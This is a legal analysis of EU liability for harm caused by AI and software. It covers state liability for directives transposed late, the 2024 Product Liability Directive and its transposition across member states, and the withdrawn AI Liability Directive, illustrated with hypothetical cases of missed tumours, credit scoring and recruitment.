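If she loses because the directive was not in national law, she can turn to the state. Andrea Francovich worked for a company in Vicenza that hardly paid him. He won a judgment against it, but the bailiffs found nothing to seize. A 1980 directive required states to set up bodies that would cover unpaid wages when an employer became insolvent, and Italy had not done so. In *Francovich* (1991) the Court of Justice held that a state must compensate people for loss caused by its failure to transpose. It set three conditions:

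1. The directive must be meant to give rights to individuals.
2. The directive itself must show what those rights are.
3. The failure to transpose must have caused the loss.

Francovich himself appears to have gained little from it. When his case came back to the Court of Justice, the judges ruled in 1995 that the directive protected only workers whose employers could go through collective insolvency proceedings. His employer apparently could not, which is why the Italian court had referred the question.

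In later cases the Court added that a breach must be sufficiently serious. In *Dillenkofer* (1996) it held that taking no steps to transpose a directive on time is a serious breach in itself, without any need to show fault. Erich Dillenkofer and other German holidaymakers had paid for package tours whose organisers went bankrupt in 1993. A directive that states had to transpose by the end of 1992 required organisers to guarantee refunds, but Germany legislated only in 1994. Germany argued that the deadline had been too short, but the Court replied that a state in that position must seek an extension from the EU institutions.

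A state that transposes a directive incorrectly can be safer from damages claims than one that does not transpose it at all. In a 1996 case brought by British Telecommunications, the United Kingdom had misread a directive on public contracts. The Court found the wording imprecise and the British reading reasonable and made in good faith, so the breach was not serious enough for damages.

The patient easily meets most of these conditions. The directive entitles anyone injured by a defective product to compensation and names who must pay, and her state has passed no law to transpose it. Causation is harder to prove, because she has to show that she would have won against the company if the directive had been in force. The judge must therefore work out how a trial would have gone with the disclosure order and presumptions she never had. The state owes her nothing if the program worked properly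 and a nurse typed in the wrong weight. It also owes her nothing if the company had no money or insurance, because she would not have been paid even if the state had transposed the directive.

Courts may also expect her to have made reasonable use of other remedies, which usually means suing the company first. The delay is risky because national time limits also apply to her claim against the state. In *Danske Slagterier* (2009), a dispute over Danish pork exports to Germany, the Court accepted that such a time limit may start to run before the state has properly transposed the directive, and that a pending infringement case against the state need not pause it. A careful lawyer would therefore file against the state early, or ask it to agree not to rely on the time limit.

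If she wins, the state must pay compensation that matches her loss. The amount should be about what the company would have owed her for her care and lost earnings, and for pain if national law compensates it. Taxpayers pay this instead of the company.

### The Commission's case against the state

Under Article 258 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Commission first sends the state a letter of formal notice. If the reply does not satisfy the Commission, it issues a reasoned opinion that sets a deadline for compliance, and after that it may go to the Court. Under Article 260(3), it can ask for a fine the first time it sues a state for not notifying measures that transpose a directive. For other breaches, including incorrect transposition, it must first win a judgment and can seek a fine only in a second case, if the state does not comply.

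In *Commission v Belgium* (2019), the Court applied Article 260(3) to Belgium's late transposition of a directive meant to make high-speed broadband networks cheaper to build. By the time of the judgment, Belgium had only a few provisions left to transpose, all in the Brussels region. The Court held that the article applies when a state has notified only some of its transposing measures, as well as when it has notified none, and ordered Belgium to pay €5,000 for each further day of delay. Fines can be much larger, as in March 2025, when Germany had to pay €34 million, about 40 cents per resident, for its late transposition of the directive that protects whistleblowers.

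Recent practice gives an idea of when a state that misses the product liability deadline might face each stage.

| Stage | Recent practice | If the state misses 9 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Letter of formal notice | About two months after the deadline | February 2027 |
| Reasoned opinion | As a rule, within six months of the letter | By August 2027 |
| Referral to the Court | 11 months after the deadline for three states late with a renewable energy directive | November 2027 |
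| Judgment and fine | 28 to 39 months after the deadline in the whistleblower cases | Spring 2029 to early 2030 |

The estimate for the letter is based on cases such as a banking directive due on 10 January 2026. The Commission had written to 22 states about it by March, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission opens infringement procedures against member states* (2026). The six-month rule for reasoned opinions is new, and the Commission has missed its own targets before. It aims to close late-transposition cases or refer them to the Court within 12 months, but in December 2025 they had lasted 15.2 months on average.

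The European Commission reports that states settle two thirds of infringement cases after the first letter and about 95% before referral to court. This suggests that the procedure pushes states to comply, though a state can also comply only after taking as long as it would have needed anyway. Cases of all kinds that closed in 2025 had lasted almost three years on average, and nearly one in five had lasted more than five years.

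The Commission intends to propose higher fines. In a first case over missing measures, the Court cannot impose more than the Commission requests, so a low request limits the penalty.

Individuals, including the patient, cannot force the Commission to bring an infringement case, as the Court ruled in *Star Fruit* in 1989. The Commission also chooses which states to pursue. Cullen International reported that only five states had transposed the renewable energy directive a year after its deadline, yet in April 2026 the Commission took just three of the others to Court. Any fine goes into the EU budget, not to the patient.

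She may still gain if the pressure gets a law passed. The directive covers all products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, so a late law ought to apply retroactively to the program that injured her. She could then sue the company under the new rules, if her claim was still in time and no court had finally dismissed it. The company would object to the retroactive change, and constitutional limits on such laws might support its objection.

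### How long she might wait

The patient should sue the company in 2027, under both the old product liability law and fault law. A trial and an appeal could easily last until 2030 or 2031. If a court asks the Court of Justice whether the old definition of a product can cover software, the referral would add about 17 months, based on the 2025 average. LF, the French vaccine patient, sued in 2020 and was still waiting for a final answer when the Court of Justice ruled in March 2026.

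If she loses because the state had not transposed the directive, a claim against the state could take another two to four years, so she might be compensated between 2032 and 2035. These dates are guesses, and national courts differ greatly in speed. Serious brain damage can justify a lawsuit of that length. If the same company's software had deleted a family's photo archive, which the directive also covers, hardly anyone would sue a company and then a state over the loss.

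## The 2024 Product Liability Directive as the test case for AI

Under the 1985 directive, lawyers could argue about whether software was a product. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) explicitly includes software in its definition of a product. Article 3 also requires maximum harmonisation, except where the directive itself lets states differ, whereas the Court of Justice had to infer the degree of harmonisation from the older text. There is hardly a more favourable case for testing whether a directive can align national rules on harm from AI, because the text is recent and detailed and its drafters had AI in mind.

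### Software and the companies behind it

The recitals, which give the reasons for the rules, name AI systems as an example of software and include subscription programs.

Under the directive, information is not a product, and the recitals exclude the content of digital files, such as e-books, as well as bare source code. The directive therefore covers a program that calculates the wrong dose of a medicine but not a medical e-book that prints the wrong dose. Chatbots are harder to classify because they are software, but the harm comes from text that a user reads and believes. A court could treat a dangerous answer as mere information or as a malfunction of the program. The second reading seems better, because a chatbot composes its answers while it runs and its developer can make dangerous answers less frequent. No court can have ruled on this yet, since the directive covers only products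 launched after 8 December 2026.

Free and open-source software is exempt if it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into its own product, the company is liable for the defects, not the volunteers who wrote the software. Supplying software in return for personal data is commercial even if the software is free of charge, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve security, compatibility or interoperability. Januschewsky, an Austrian blogger about to release an app, suspects that a free tool on a company's website would not be exempt, but isn't sure. It is also unclear whether the exemption covers AI models that large companies let anyone download.

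Several companies usually contribute to an AI system, and the directive assigns each a role. Suppose a Canadian firm trains a general model for reading images, a Dutch company builds it into a program that detects tumours, and a hospital group retrains the program on its own patients. The Dutch company is the manufacturer. The Canadian firm is liable as the manufacturer of a component if its model made the program defective. The hospital group also becomes a manufacturer if its retraining is a "substantial modification" outside the Dutch company's control. Product safety law defines what is substantial. Where it sets no threshold, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way not foreseen in the original risk assessment, and must also create or increase a hazard or change its nature.

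An injured patient can claim the full amount from any of them that is liable. The Canadian firm is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the Dutch company's design or instructions, and the hospital group is not liable if it proves that the damage relates to a part it did not modify.

If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the patient can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If there is neither, the patient can sue the fulfilment service, the business that stores and ships the goods. A retailer is liable only if the patient asks it to name someone higher up the supply chain and it fails to do so within a month.

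This chain suits physical goods better than cloud services. A Canadian company that sells online access to its software may have no importer, and no warehouse ships anything. Unless the company has an authorised representative, the patient may have only the Canadian company to sue. Aligned rules help her less if she has to enforce a judgment in Canada.

### Defects that appear after the sale

Manufacturers can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when they put the product on the market. That defence suits a product like a kettle, but an AI system may change every month, and its manufacturer may be the one changing it.

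Article 11 therefore withdraws the defence when the defect comes from software, an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates, itself or through someone else. A provider that runs an AI system on its own servers will almost always meet that test.

Courts must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning after it is sold affects its safety. Under the recitals, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes, so a developer cannot avoid liability by arguing that nobody programmed the dangerous behaviour.

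Under the directive, a product is not defective merely because a better version exists. The directive does not require anyone to issue updates, but a manufacturer that fails to supply a necessary safety update may have to pay for the resulting harm. A court may reduce the compensation if the owner carelessly ignored an update that would have prevented the harm, but not because a hacker contributed to it.

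The date of a change can also decide which law applies. When an update or continuous learning substantially modifies a system, the recitals treat the result as a new product from that moment. A diagnostic program launched in 2025 and substantially altered in 2027 should therefore move from the old directive to the new one. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum/Rectificatif* (2026), published in the Official Journal in May 2026, brought the new directive's starting date forward by a day and treated the old date as an obvious error in all language versions.

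A new product also starts a new ten-year period, after which claims lapse. The limit is now 25 years for injuries that are slow to emerge, which might have helped LF, the French vaccine patient.

### Getting the evidence

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. What has changed is how she can do it.

Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must be able to protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand, which matters when it consists of very long logs. According to the recitals, evidence includes new documents that the defendant has to compile from what it holds. Defendants can also request evidence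 from claimants.

Article 10 then sets out when the court must presume what she cannot prove directly.

| What the court finds | What it presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | The defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The defect |
| An obvious malfunction in normal or foreseeable use caused the damage | The defect |
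| The product is defective, and such a defect typically causes this kind of damage | The causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The defendant can rebut every one of these presumptions.

The rule on mandatory safety requirements ties liability to the AI Act. The recitals give the example of a product that cannot log its own operation although the law requires it to. A court may therefore presume that an AI system is defective if its provider fails to meet a logging duty.

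The last presumption is the most important for opaque systems, and it has two conditions. First, the claimant must face excessive difficulties in proving her case, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity. The recitals mention machine learning as a reason to find such complexity. Under the recitals, she must argue that these difficulties exist but does not have to prove them, and she should not be expected to explain how the AI system works. Second, she must show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. Without the presumption, she would have to meet the ordinary national standard of proof, which often requires a high degree of probability.

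National law still sets that standard, along with the rules on pre-trial disclosure, how specific a request must be, evidence held by third parties and penalties for refusing to disclose. Courts in two member states could therefore both apply Articles 9 and 10 correctly and still set different requirements for the same claimant.

### Defects that nobody could have discovered

The directive keeps the development risk defence. The defence depends on the most advanced objective knowledge available, so a manufacturer cannot rely on it merely by showing that its own engineers did not know of the defect.

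This defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, not on whether anyone can explain it. AI developers may be tempted to rely on it because nobody can fully explain why a large neural network gives a particular answer. But if a tumour detector fails on scans from a certain machine, a test on such scans will reveal the failure even if the cause remains unclear. The defence fits better where the failure depends on conditions that no reasonable test would have included.

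Control over the product narrows the defence further. The recitals refer to the state of knowledge during the whole period in which the manufacturer controlled the product. A flaw that was undiscoverable at launch may become discoverable two years later, while the provider can still send out updates. On that reading, the provider must keep up with research for as long as it has control. The wording of Article 11 is less clear, because it mentions the time of launch "or" the period of control, and a provider will surely argue that it can choose between them.

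Article 18 gives states two ways to exclude the defence. A state that already excludes it may keep its rule if it notifies the text to the Commission by 9 December 2026. A state that wants a new exclusion must limit it to specific categories of products, justify it by a public interest and keep it proportionate. It must also notify the Commission and wait up to six months for a non-binding opinion. A government could probably exclude the defence for diagnostic AI, but it would be harder to argue that all software is a specific category.

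Luxembourg, like Finland, had abolished the defence for all products. If Luxembourg does not notify its rule by 9 December, it may have to use the procedure for new exclusions, which does not allow one covering all products.

### Harm that falls outside

The directive does not cover many of the harms people associate with AI. Its recitals list discrimination, pure economic loss and privacy infringements among the harms that do not by themselves trigger liability. Someone who loses their savings through a trading program, or is wrongly denied a loan by a scoring system, has no claim under the directive, however defective the system is. They have to rely on a contract, data protection law, equality law or a national fault rule instead.

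Psychological harm counts only if it is medically recognised. Months of anxiety after a false diagnosis may therefore not be enough on their own, but diagnosed depression would be.

The rules on data are narrow too. A family can claim for photos that a defective program destroyed, unless the family can restore them for free. The directive excludes data used even partly for professional purposes, so a freelance translator who keeps family photos and client files in the same archive cannot claim for the client files. The directive is more generous with physical property. If the translator uses one laptop for both work and films, and defective software makes it catch fire, the directive covers the laptop.

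For the harms the directive covers, states may no longer cap a producer's total liability, and a company cannot exclude its liability to the injured person in its terms of use.

### Transposition on 6 December 2026

Few member states were ready three days before the transposition deadline. The law firm Reed Smith counted the states that were ready in its *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), using their status in late summer. Germany and Austria have made progress since then.

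| Stage | Late summer 2026 | 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished | 3: Hungary, Croatia, Lithuania | At least 4, with Germany |
| Draft law | 12: Belgium, Cyprus, Czechia, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden | Up to 12, without Germany and with Austria |
| Early steps | 7: Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania | Up to 6, without Austria |
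| No known movement | 5: Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain | Up to 5 |

The right-hand column is a cautious estimate. Slovakia and the Netherlands had bills in parliament in late summer and expected to pass them in the autumn, while Bulgaria and Estonia planned to send out proposals in September. Such counts also go out of date quickly. On 24 June, Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by another law firm, listed Lithuania among the states without significant progress, and the Lithuanian parliament adopted its act the next day.

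If the average deficit for newly due directives holds, about 17 of the 27 states will be late.

Germany took about a year to turn its first published draft into law. The justice ministry published the draft in September 2025 and revised it that December, after a consultation. The government sent the bill to parliament in early 2026, the Bundestag passed it on 8 October and, according to Januschewsky, it appeared in the federal law gazette on 27 October. The law covers apps, software and AI systems, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026). DIHK (2025), the umbrella organisation of the German chambers of commerce, complained that the first draft widened the scope beyond what EU law required and lacked procedural safeguards that EU law permitted. Faegre Drinker describes the revised bill as aiming for a one-to-one transposition of the directive.

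Austria is further behind and, without a government bill, will almost certainly miss the deadline. Its ministry draft, which would entirely replace the 1988 product liability act, reached parliament on 23 October for a consultation that closed on 12 November.

The Netherlands started early but moved slowly, publishing a draft amending the Civil Code in April 2025 and later sending it to the Council of State for advice. Reed Smith placed it among the states furthest along in late summer. France, one of the largest markets in the Union, had a working group of several ministries and was consulting interested parties, but had not published a draft.

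A company that launches a diagnostic program across Europe on 10 December will be subject to the new rules in some countries and the 1985 rules in others. Patients in countries still applying the 1985 rules have only the remedies that EU law offers against states that transpose a directive late.

### Where the national texts already differ

The finished laws and drafts mostly follow the directive closely. Some of their differences are allowed by the directive, but others may exceed its limits.

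| State | What it does | Does the directive permit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | Excludes the development risk defence for all products | Yes, if it notified its existing rule by 9 December 2026 |
| Hungary | Limits the defence for medicines | Yes, under Article 18 |
| Germany | Awards for pain and suffering follow its general civil law | Yes, Article 6 leaves this to national law |
| Netherlands | Draft does not expressly require medical recognition of psychological harm | Doubtful, a court must decide |
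| Finland, Sweden | Drafts drop "excessive" from "excessive difficulties" | No express permission, a court must decide |
| Denmark | Draft makes distributors liable unless they disprove fault | Disputed, a court must decide |
| Finland | Draft rules out orders to create new documents, and fines for refusal | Fines are a national matter, a court must decide on the documents |
| Germany, Slovakia | Drafts omit a rule protecting small software firms | Probably, if contract law gives the same result |

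A manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its product may agree by contract not to recover from that firm any compensation it pays a victim, and the directive requires states to respect that agreement. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, reports that Germany considered a special provision unnecessary because its contract law already allows such agreements. If German contract law has the same effect, leaving out the provision looks harmless.

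Compensation for pain is still the clearest example of variation that the directive permits. States decide whether claimants are compensated for non-material loss, and how much. But the directive defines the injury that a claimant must first have suffered, and it requires "medically recognised damage to psychological health". The Dutch draft does not state that requirement. A Dutch judge can avoid a conflict by reading it into the text.

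Denmark's new draft rules reopen a dispute over retailer liability that reached the Court of Justice in a case between Skov, an egg producer, and Bilka, a shop. In 2006 the Court ruled that Denmark could make retailers liable for a producer's fault but could not transfer the producer's strict liability to them. Under the new draft, the injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, and the distributor must then prove that there was no fault. According to Inside Privacy, this includes fault by businesses further up the supply chain. Denmark relies on Article 2 of the 2024 Directive, which preserves liability on grounds other than the defectiveness of a product.

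A shop that sells eggs may be able to disprove fault. A shop that sells a device with a built-in AI system would have to show that developers it has never met trained and tested the system carefully. If it can hardly ever show this, it is in practice strictly liable, which the Court ruled out in 2006. Denmark can argue that the shop escapes liability whenever the evidence shows careful development, and that reversing the burden of proof does not change the ground of liability. Denmark has the stronger argument on the wording of Article 2, but the purpose of the ceiling favours the distributors.

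Finland's approach to disclosure is partly defensible because the directive leaves penalties to national law, and a company that withholds relevant evidence already risks a presumption of defect. But the Finnish draft lets courts order only how a company presents existing evidence, while the directive's recitals count newly compiled documents as evidence. Denmark's draft expressly allows courts to order such documents. Recitals guide interpretation but are not binding as articles are, so the Court of Justice would have to decide whether Article 9 itself requires Finland to go further. This matters in AI cases because a table of error rates by age group or type of scanner may not exist until somebody compiles it.

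The change to "excessive difficulties" matters most. Faegre Drinker notes that only Finland and Sweden have dropped "excessive", and thinks this could make the presumptions materially easier to trigger. The European Justice Forum, a Brussels business group, has criticised the Swedish draft for vague standards and asked the Commission for guidance on the presumptions. It has an interest in a high threshold, but the legal objection is sound, because Article 3 forbids stricter rules and a lower threshold for claimants is stricter on manufacturers.

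The two governments have a defence. The recitals leave national courts to assess difficulties case by case, so "excessive" has no fixed measure. The Court of Justice also judged the British development risk defence in 1997 by the results that British courts would reach. Swedish judges must interpret their law in line with the directive, and the Swedish wording allows them to read "difficulties" as "excessive difficulties". The difference would then be only in wording, but if they apply the shorter phrase literally, Swedish claimants will have an easier case than the directive allows.

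Faegre Drinker also reports that the Swedish draft's definition of a defect omits the directive's reference to mandatory safety requirements, and counts this as another extension of liability. The omission seems more likely to narrow liability, if it has any effect. Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, so removing the second ground takes an argument away from the claimant.

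### One missed tumour in Leipzig and in Malmö

Suppose a woman has a mammogram in spring 2027. The clinic uses a cloud program, launched that January by a private company, that sorts scans into suspicious and clear. It marks hers as clear, and a radiologist agrees after a brief look. Eighteen months later she learns she has cancer that has spread. A second radiologist examines the old scan and sees the tumour. Her claim would fall under the new German act in Leipzig and, assuming Sweden enacts its draft unchanged, under the new Swedish act in Malmö.

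The first steps are the same in both countries. The program is a product, the company is its manufacturer and her injury is damage that the directive covers. The second radiologist's opinion makes her claim plausible, so either court can order the company to disclose its logs and test results. German judges may need time to get used to this, because disclosure on this scale is foreign to German law, as the insurers' association GDV observed. If the company refused, both courts would presume a defect, but in this example it complies in both countries.

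She then has to prove that the program is defective. One missed tumour is not enough, because every method of screening misses some, and it is hardly an obvious malfunction. She can argue that the program, like a smoke alarm, is meant to prevent damage, and the directive tells courts to consider whether such a product failed to do so. In the company's data, the program misses about one tumour in ten. The rate appears much higher for women with dense breast tissue, like hers, but the company tested too few of them to be sure.

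Her expert thinks the program is probably unsafe for such women. To be nearly certain, someone would have to run it on several thousand scans with known outcomes, which would take eight months and cost €80,000.

At this point the two courts can reach different results. The German judge asks whether proof is *excessively* difficult. The test is slow and expensive but possible, and expert evidence in medical cases is often slow and expensive too. If the judge decides that the difficulty is not excessive, the claimant must prove the defect to the ordinary German standard, and an expert who says "likely" will probably not be enough. She then loses unless she can fund the test. The Swedish judge asks only whether the claimant faces difficulties because the case is technically complex, and she plainly does. Since a defect is likely, the court presumes it, and the company has to run the test itself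 if it wants to rebut the presumption.

The missing word matters only in some cases. If the company had deleted the 2027 version of the program, nobody could run the test, so the difficulty would be excessive in Leipzig too, and she would win the presumption in both cities. If her expert thought a defect merely possible, she would lose in both. A German judge who takes the recitals seriously may also find excessive difficulties in most machine learning cases, which would make the gap between the two laws very small. The size of the gap depends as much on how strict German judges turn out to be as on what Sweden enacts.

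If she gets past this step, the rest is again similar. Late discovery is a typical consequence of a program that misses tumours, so the court can presume the causal link. The radiologist's mistake does not reduce the company's liability to the patient, who could separately sue the clinic for fault. The company can plead development risk in both countries, but that defence is weak if a test on dense tissue would have exposed the problem before launch. It could not use this defence in Helsinki. National law in each place would govern the award for her pain.

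A patient who lives in Leipzig would not normally get the Swedish threshold by suing in Sweden, although Faegre Drinker warns that national differences may encourage forum shopping. For product liability claims, the EU's Rome II Regulation normally points first to the law of the country where the injured person lives, if the product was on sale there, so the differences mainly affect people according to where they live.

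Either court could ask the Court of Justice what "excessive" requires and whether Sweden may leave it out. Her cancer comes to light in late 2028, and a court hearing her lawsuit could refer these questions in 2030. At its average pace, the Court of Justice would answer in 2031 or 2032. The Commission must publish its first evaluation of the directive by 9 December 2030, probably before any such ruling. It will have a new source of evidence, because states must publish final judgments of their appeal and supreme courts on claims under the directive, and the Commission must collect them in a public database. Settlements and unappealed judgments will still be missing, as they largely were in 2018.

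## Fault liability for AI and the directive that was withdrawn

Victims of discrimination and companies cannot rely on the 2024 product liability directive, so they depend mainly on national law, and usually on its fault rules. The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have aligned a small part of those rules.

### One credit score in three countries

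Suppose a credit agency rates small companies with an AI system that its engineers trained on data from too few bakeries. The system gives a healthy bakery a poor score, so a bank refuses it a loan, and the bakery loses a supply contract that would have earned it €40,000. The bakery has no contract with the agency, so it has to prove that the agency was careless and that this caused its loss.

In Germany the bakery will probably lose before a court examines the AI system, because Section 823 of the German Civil Code protects life, health, freedom, property and similar rights but does not cover lost profit on its own. There are exceptions, for instance if the agency meant to cause harm or broke a statute that protects businesses like the bakery, but careless training of a model is unlikely to qualify.

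The French rule, Article 1240 of the Civil Code, has no such list. Anyone whose fault causes damage must compensate for it, including lost profit. If it is unclear whether the bank would have lent the money on a correct score, a French judge can award part of the €40,000 for the lost chance. German courts generally don't award damages for a lost chance, so a claimant who cannot convince the judge that the wrong score caused the loss gets nothing.

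Under section 2911 of the Czech Civil Code, by contrast, a court presumes negligence once the claimant shows that the defendant caused the damage by breaking a statutory duty. The agency would then have to show that it had taken care. But Czech law is nearly as reluctant as German law to compensate purely financial loss, so the presumption may help the bakery little.

| | Germany | France | Czechia |
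|---|---|---|---|
| Who proves carelessness | Claimant, though courts presume it in some cases, such as claims against manufacturers | Claimant | Defendant must disprove it after a breach of statutory duty |
| Causation | Judge must be convinced | Judge may infer it from serious, precise and consistent evidence, and may compensate a lost chance | Claimant proves it |
| Purely financial loss | Only in exceptional cases | Yes | Only in exceptional cases |
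| Non-material loss | Only where a statute allows it | Yes | Only where a statute or contract allows it |

French victims may not need to prove fault, because Article 1242 makes the keeper of a thing liable for the harm it causes, but lawyers disagree about whether software can be a "thing".

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) for the proposal called the differences between national traditions "entrenched and longstanding" and rejected any broad harmonisation of tort law, the law of compensation outside contract. The Commission therefore left the definitions of fault and damage alone and addressed only the problems of proof that it thought AI made worse, so its proposal would have changed nothing for the bakery in Germany.

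### The internal-market test

Even a narrow directive needs a legal basis, and the Commission chose Article 114. The main limits on the power this article gives come from *Germany v Parliament and Council* (2000), case C-376/98, usually known as *Tobacco Advertising*. Germany had opposed a 1998 directive that banned nearly all tobacco advertising and sponsorship in the EU. It lost the vote and sued, and the Court of Justice annulled the directive.

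The Court held that the EU has no general power to regulate the internal market. A measure must genuinely aim to improve the conditions for that market. It is not enough that national laws differ and might in theory obstruct trade. Lawmakers may act against future obstacles only if those obstacles are likely and the measure is designed to prevent them. If they justify a measure by pointing to distorted competition, the distortion must be appreciable. Lawmakers could have banned tobacco advertisements in magazines, because magazines cross borders, but banning them on parasols and ashtrays did not help trade in those products.

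The Commission therefore had to show that differing fault rules hindered trade in AI, or soon would, and that its directive would help.

Its best-known evidence was a 2020 survey of European companies by the polling firm Ipsos. Among companies that planned to use AI but had not yet started, 43% named liability as an external obstacle, more than named any other. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2023) gives a figure of 33% for enterprises generally. The survey shows that companies worry about being sued, but not that they worry about differences between member states' rules, since a Portuguese company that sells only in Portugal could give the same answer.

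The Commission's own consultation was worse for its case, which relied on legal uncertainty for businesses as one of the main obstacles. Of the 85 business respondents, 52% disagreed that it was uncertain how national liability rules would apply to AI, and 32% agreed. The Commission suggested that companies had answered as future defendants, without considering the benefits of clearer rules or that they might be victims themselves. That may well be right, but it left the Commission without the support of the businesses it said it wanted to help.

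The European Commission also admitted that the problem had not yet appeared in any court case, because most of the AI systems concerned were not on the market. As evidence of future obstacles, it pointed to national AI strategies in Czechia, Italy, Malta, Poland and Portugal that mentioned clarifying liability. These mentions were far from draft legislation, but the prediction has since gained some support because Italy's AI law of September 2025 authorised the government to write special rules on the burden of proof in civil claims involving AI.

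The Commission estimated that the proposal would add €500 million to €1.1 billion in market value, a figure it reached by multiplying one assumption by another. Its contractor, Deloitte, estimated that uncertain and differing liability rules would affect between €10.2 billion and €21.3 billion of the EU's AI market in 2025, and the Commission took 5% of that. The 5% came from a study of six uses of AI, among them autonomous vehicles and robot lawnmowers, under policies that included strict liability for certain applications. The proposal included no strict liability. The Commission chose the bottom of the study's range to allow for this, but the percentage was still an estimate for different policies.

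The cost estimates were equally hypothetical. The Commission assumed that insurance premiums for AI risks would rise by 15%, or €5.35 million to €16.1 million a year. On these figures the benefits are 70 to 90 times the costs, a ratio high enough to cast doubt on the estimates.

The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2022) reviewed a draft impact assessment for the directive in April 2022 and gave an opinion of "positive with reservations". It found that the draft did not support the claim that benefits to business outweighed costs, and that the economic study had not modelled the options the Commission was comparing. It also asked why differing national rules justified a law on AI alone, when tort law differs just as much for other products and services. When the Commission published the proposal, it described the Board's opinion in the memorandum as "a positive opinion with comments".

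The final assessment answered the Board's question by citing AI's importance for growth and the resistance a wider reform would meet. Those are good reasons to start with AI, but they do not show that differing fault rules obstruct trade in AI more than trade in anything else.

The Court would probably still have upheld the directive. It has been more lenient since 2000, and in 2006 it accepted a narrower ban on tobacco advertising. Italy's law also makes the prediction that national rules would diverge look reasonable. The thin evidence did more political than legal damage, because any government that disliked the proposal could ask what problem it solved.

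### How the proposal worked

Article 1(4) made the proposal a minimum harmonisation measure, so the Czech presumption of negligence and the French liability for things would have remained in force. The proposal covered claims by companies as well as individuals, for any loss that national law compensates. It applied to anyone at fault, including businesses that only use AI.

Article 3 dealt with access to evidence, and only for high-risk AI systems. It worked in four steps.

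1. The injured person asks the system's provider or user for relevant evidence, and the company refuses.
2. She asks a court to order disclosure, presenting enough facts to make a claim plausible. She can do this before she sues anyone.
3. The court orders disclosure within much the same limits as under the 2024 product liability directive. It can also order a company to preserve evidence.
4. If a defendant disobeys, the court presumes that it broke the duty of care that the evidence would have helped to prove. The defendant can rebut this.

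The company faces no penalty for ignoring her first letter, because the presumption applies only to a defendant who disobeys a court order. If someone other than the defendant holds the evidence, she must first make all proportionate attempts to get it from the defendant.

Article 4 dealt with causation. An AI system adds a link to the causal chain between a person's carelessness and the harm, and the claimant would normally have to prove every link.

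| What must be established | Under the proposal |
|---|---|
| The defendant broke a duty of care meant to prevent this kind of harm | Claimant proves it, unless the defendant disobeyed a disclosure order |
| The breach influenced what the AI system did or failed to do | Court presumes it if it is reasonably likely |
| The system's output, or its failure to produce one, caused the damage | Claimant proves it |

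One of the Commission's examples shows why the middle link is the difficult one to prove. A cleaning robot in a pedestrian street fails to detect a colourful pram in front of a similarly patterned advertising banner, hits the pram and injures the baby. If the cleaning company had neglected to install a software update, the family could prove the neglect and the collision, but hardly anyone could prove that the updated robot would have detected the pram. Under Article 4 the court could presume that it would have, and the company would have to show that the update would have made no difference.

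The presumption had many exceptions. If the claimant sued the provider of a high-risk system, only five kinds of failure under the AI Act counted as fault, such as poor training data or inadequate provision for human oversight. The court could not apply the presumption to a high-risk system if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise. For other systems, the court could apply it only if proving the causal link was excessively difficult for the claimant. The presumption did not apply to a private person who switched on a system, such as a robot lawnmower, and let it run. Claimants also could not use a company's failure to file paperwork to establish the causal link.

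Under Recital 15, the proposal did not apply when an AI system only advised a person who then made the decision. The Commission reasoned that the claimant could trace the harm to a human act, as in a case without AI. The woman in Leipzig whose cancer a program and a radiologist both missed would have had little help from the proposal in a fault claim against the clinic, since the radiologist had looked at the scan.

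### A rejected engineer

Suppose an engineer applies for a job at a machine builder that screens applicants with another company's recruitment system. The system scores 1,400 applications, 1,000 from men and 400 from women, and sends the 40 highest-scoring to a recruiter. Its developer trained it on ten years of hiring decisions that had mostly favoured men, and it deducts points for career breaks. The engineer had taken 18 months of parental leave, and she is rejected without anyone reading her application.

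Under existing law, her best claim is against the employer. EU equality directives already ease her burden of proof. If she establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the employer must disprove it. Statistics would be enough, but only the employer has them. In *Meister* (2012), a German company had twice rejected a Russian-born engineer without an interview, and she wanted to know whom it had hired. The Court of Justice held that EU law gave her no right to the information, though a court could count the company's refusal to disclose it in her favour. Data protection law may entitle the applicant to an explanation of how the system scored her, but probably not to the scores of the other 1,399 applicants. Whether she wins could therefore depend on how much weight the judge gives to the employer's refusal to disclose its statistics.

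Her position against the developer is worse, because the developer never considered her for a job and she would have to prove fault and causation under ordinary national rules without access to the training data.

Under the proposed directive, she could have asked a court to order both companies to hand over test records and logs, since recruitment systems are high-risk under the AI Act. If these showed that the system passed 36 men and 4 women, or 3.6% of the men and 1% of the women, she could use the figures to make the employer justify the difference.

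The European Commission expected the proposal's disclosure rules to help victims of discrimination, but the proposal applied only to fault-based claims. Since *Dekker* (1990), the Court of Justice has held that an employer's civil liability for sex discrimination cannot depend on fault, so a well-advised employer would have argued that a victim's strongest claim fell outside the rules. The victim could probably have avoided this problem by requesting the evidence for a fault claim against the developer, then using it against both the developer and the employer.

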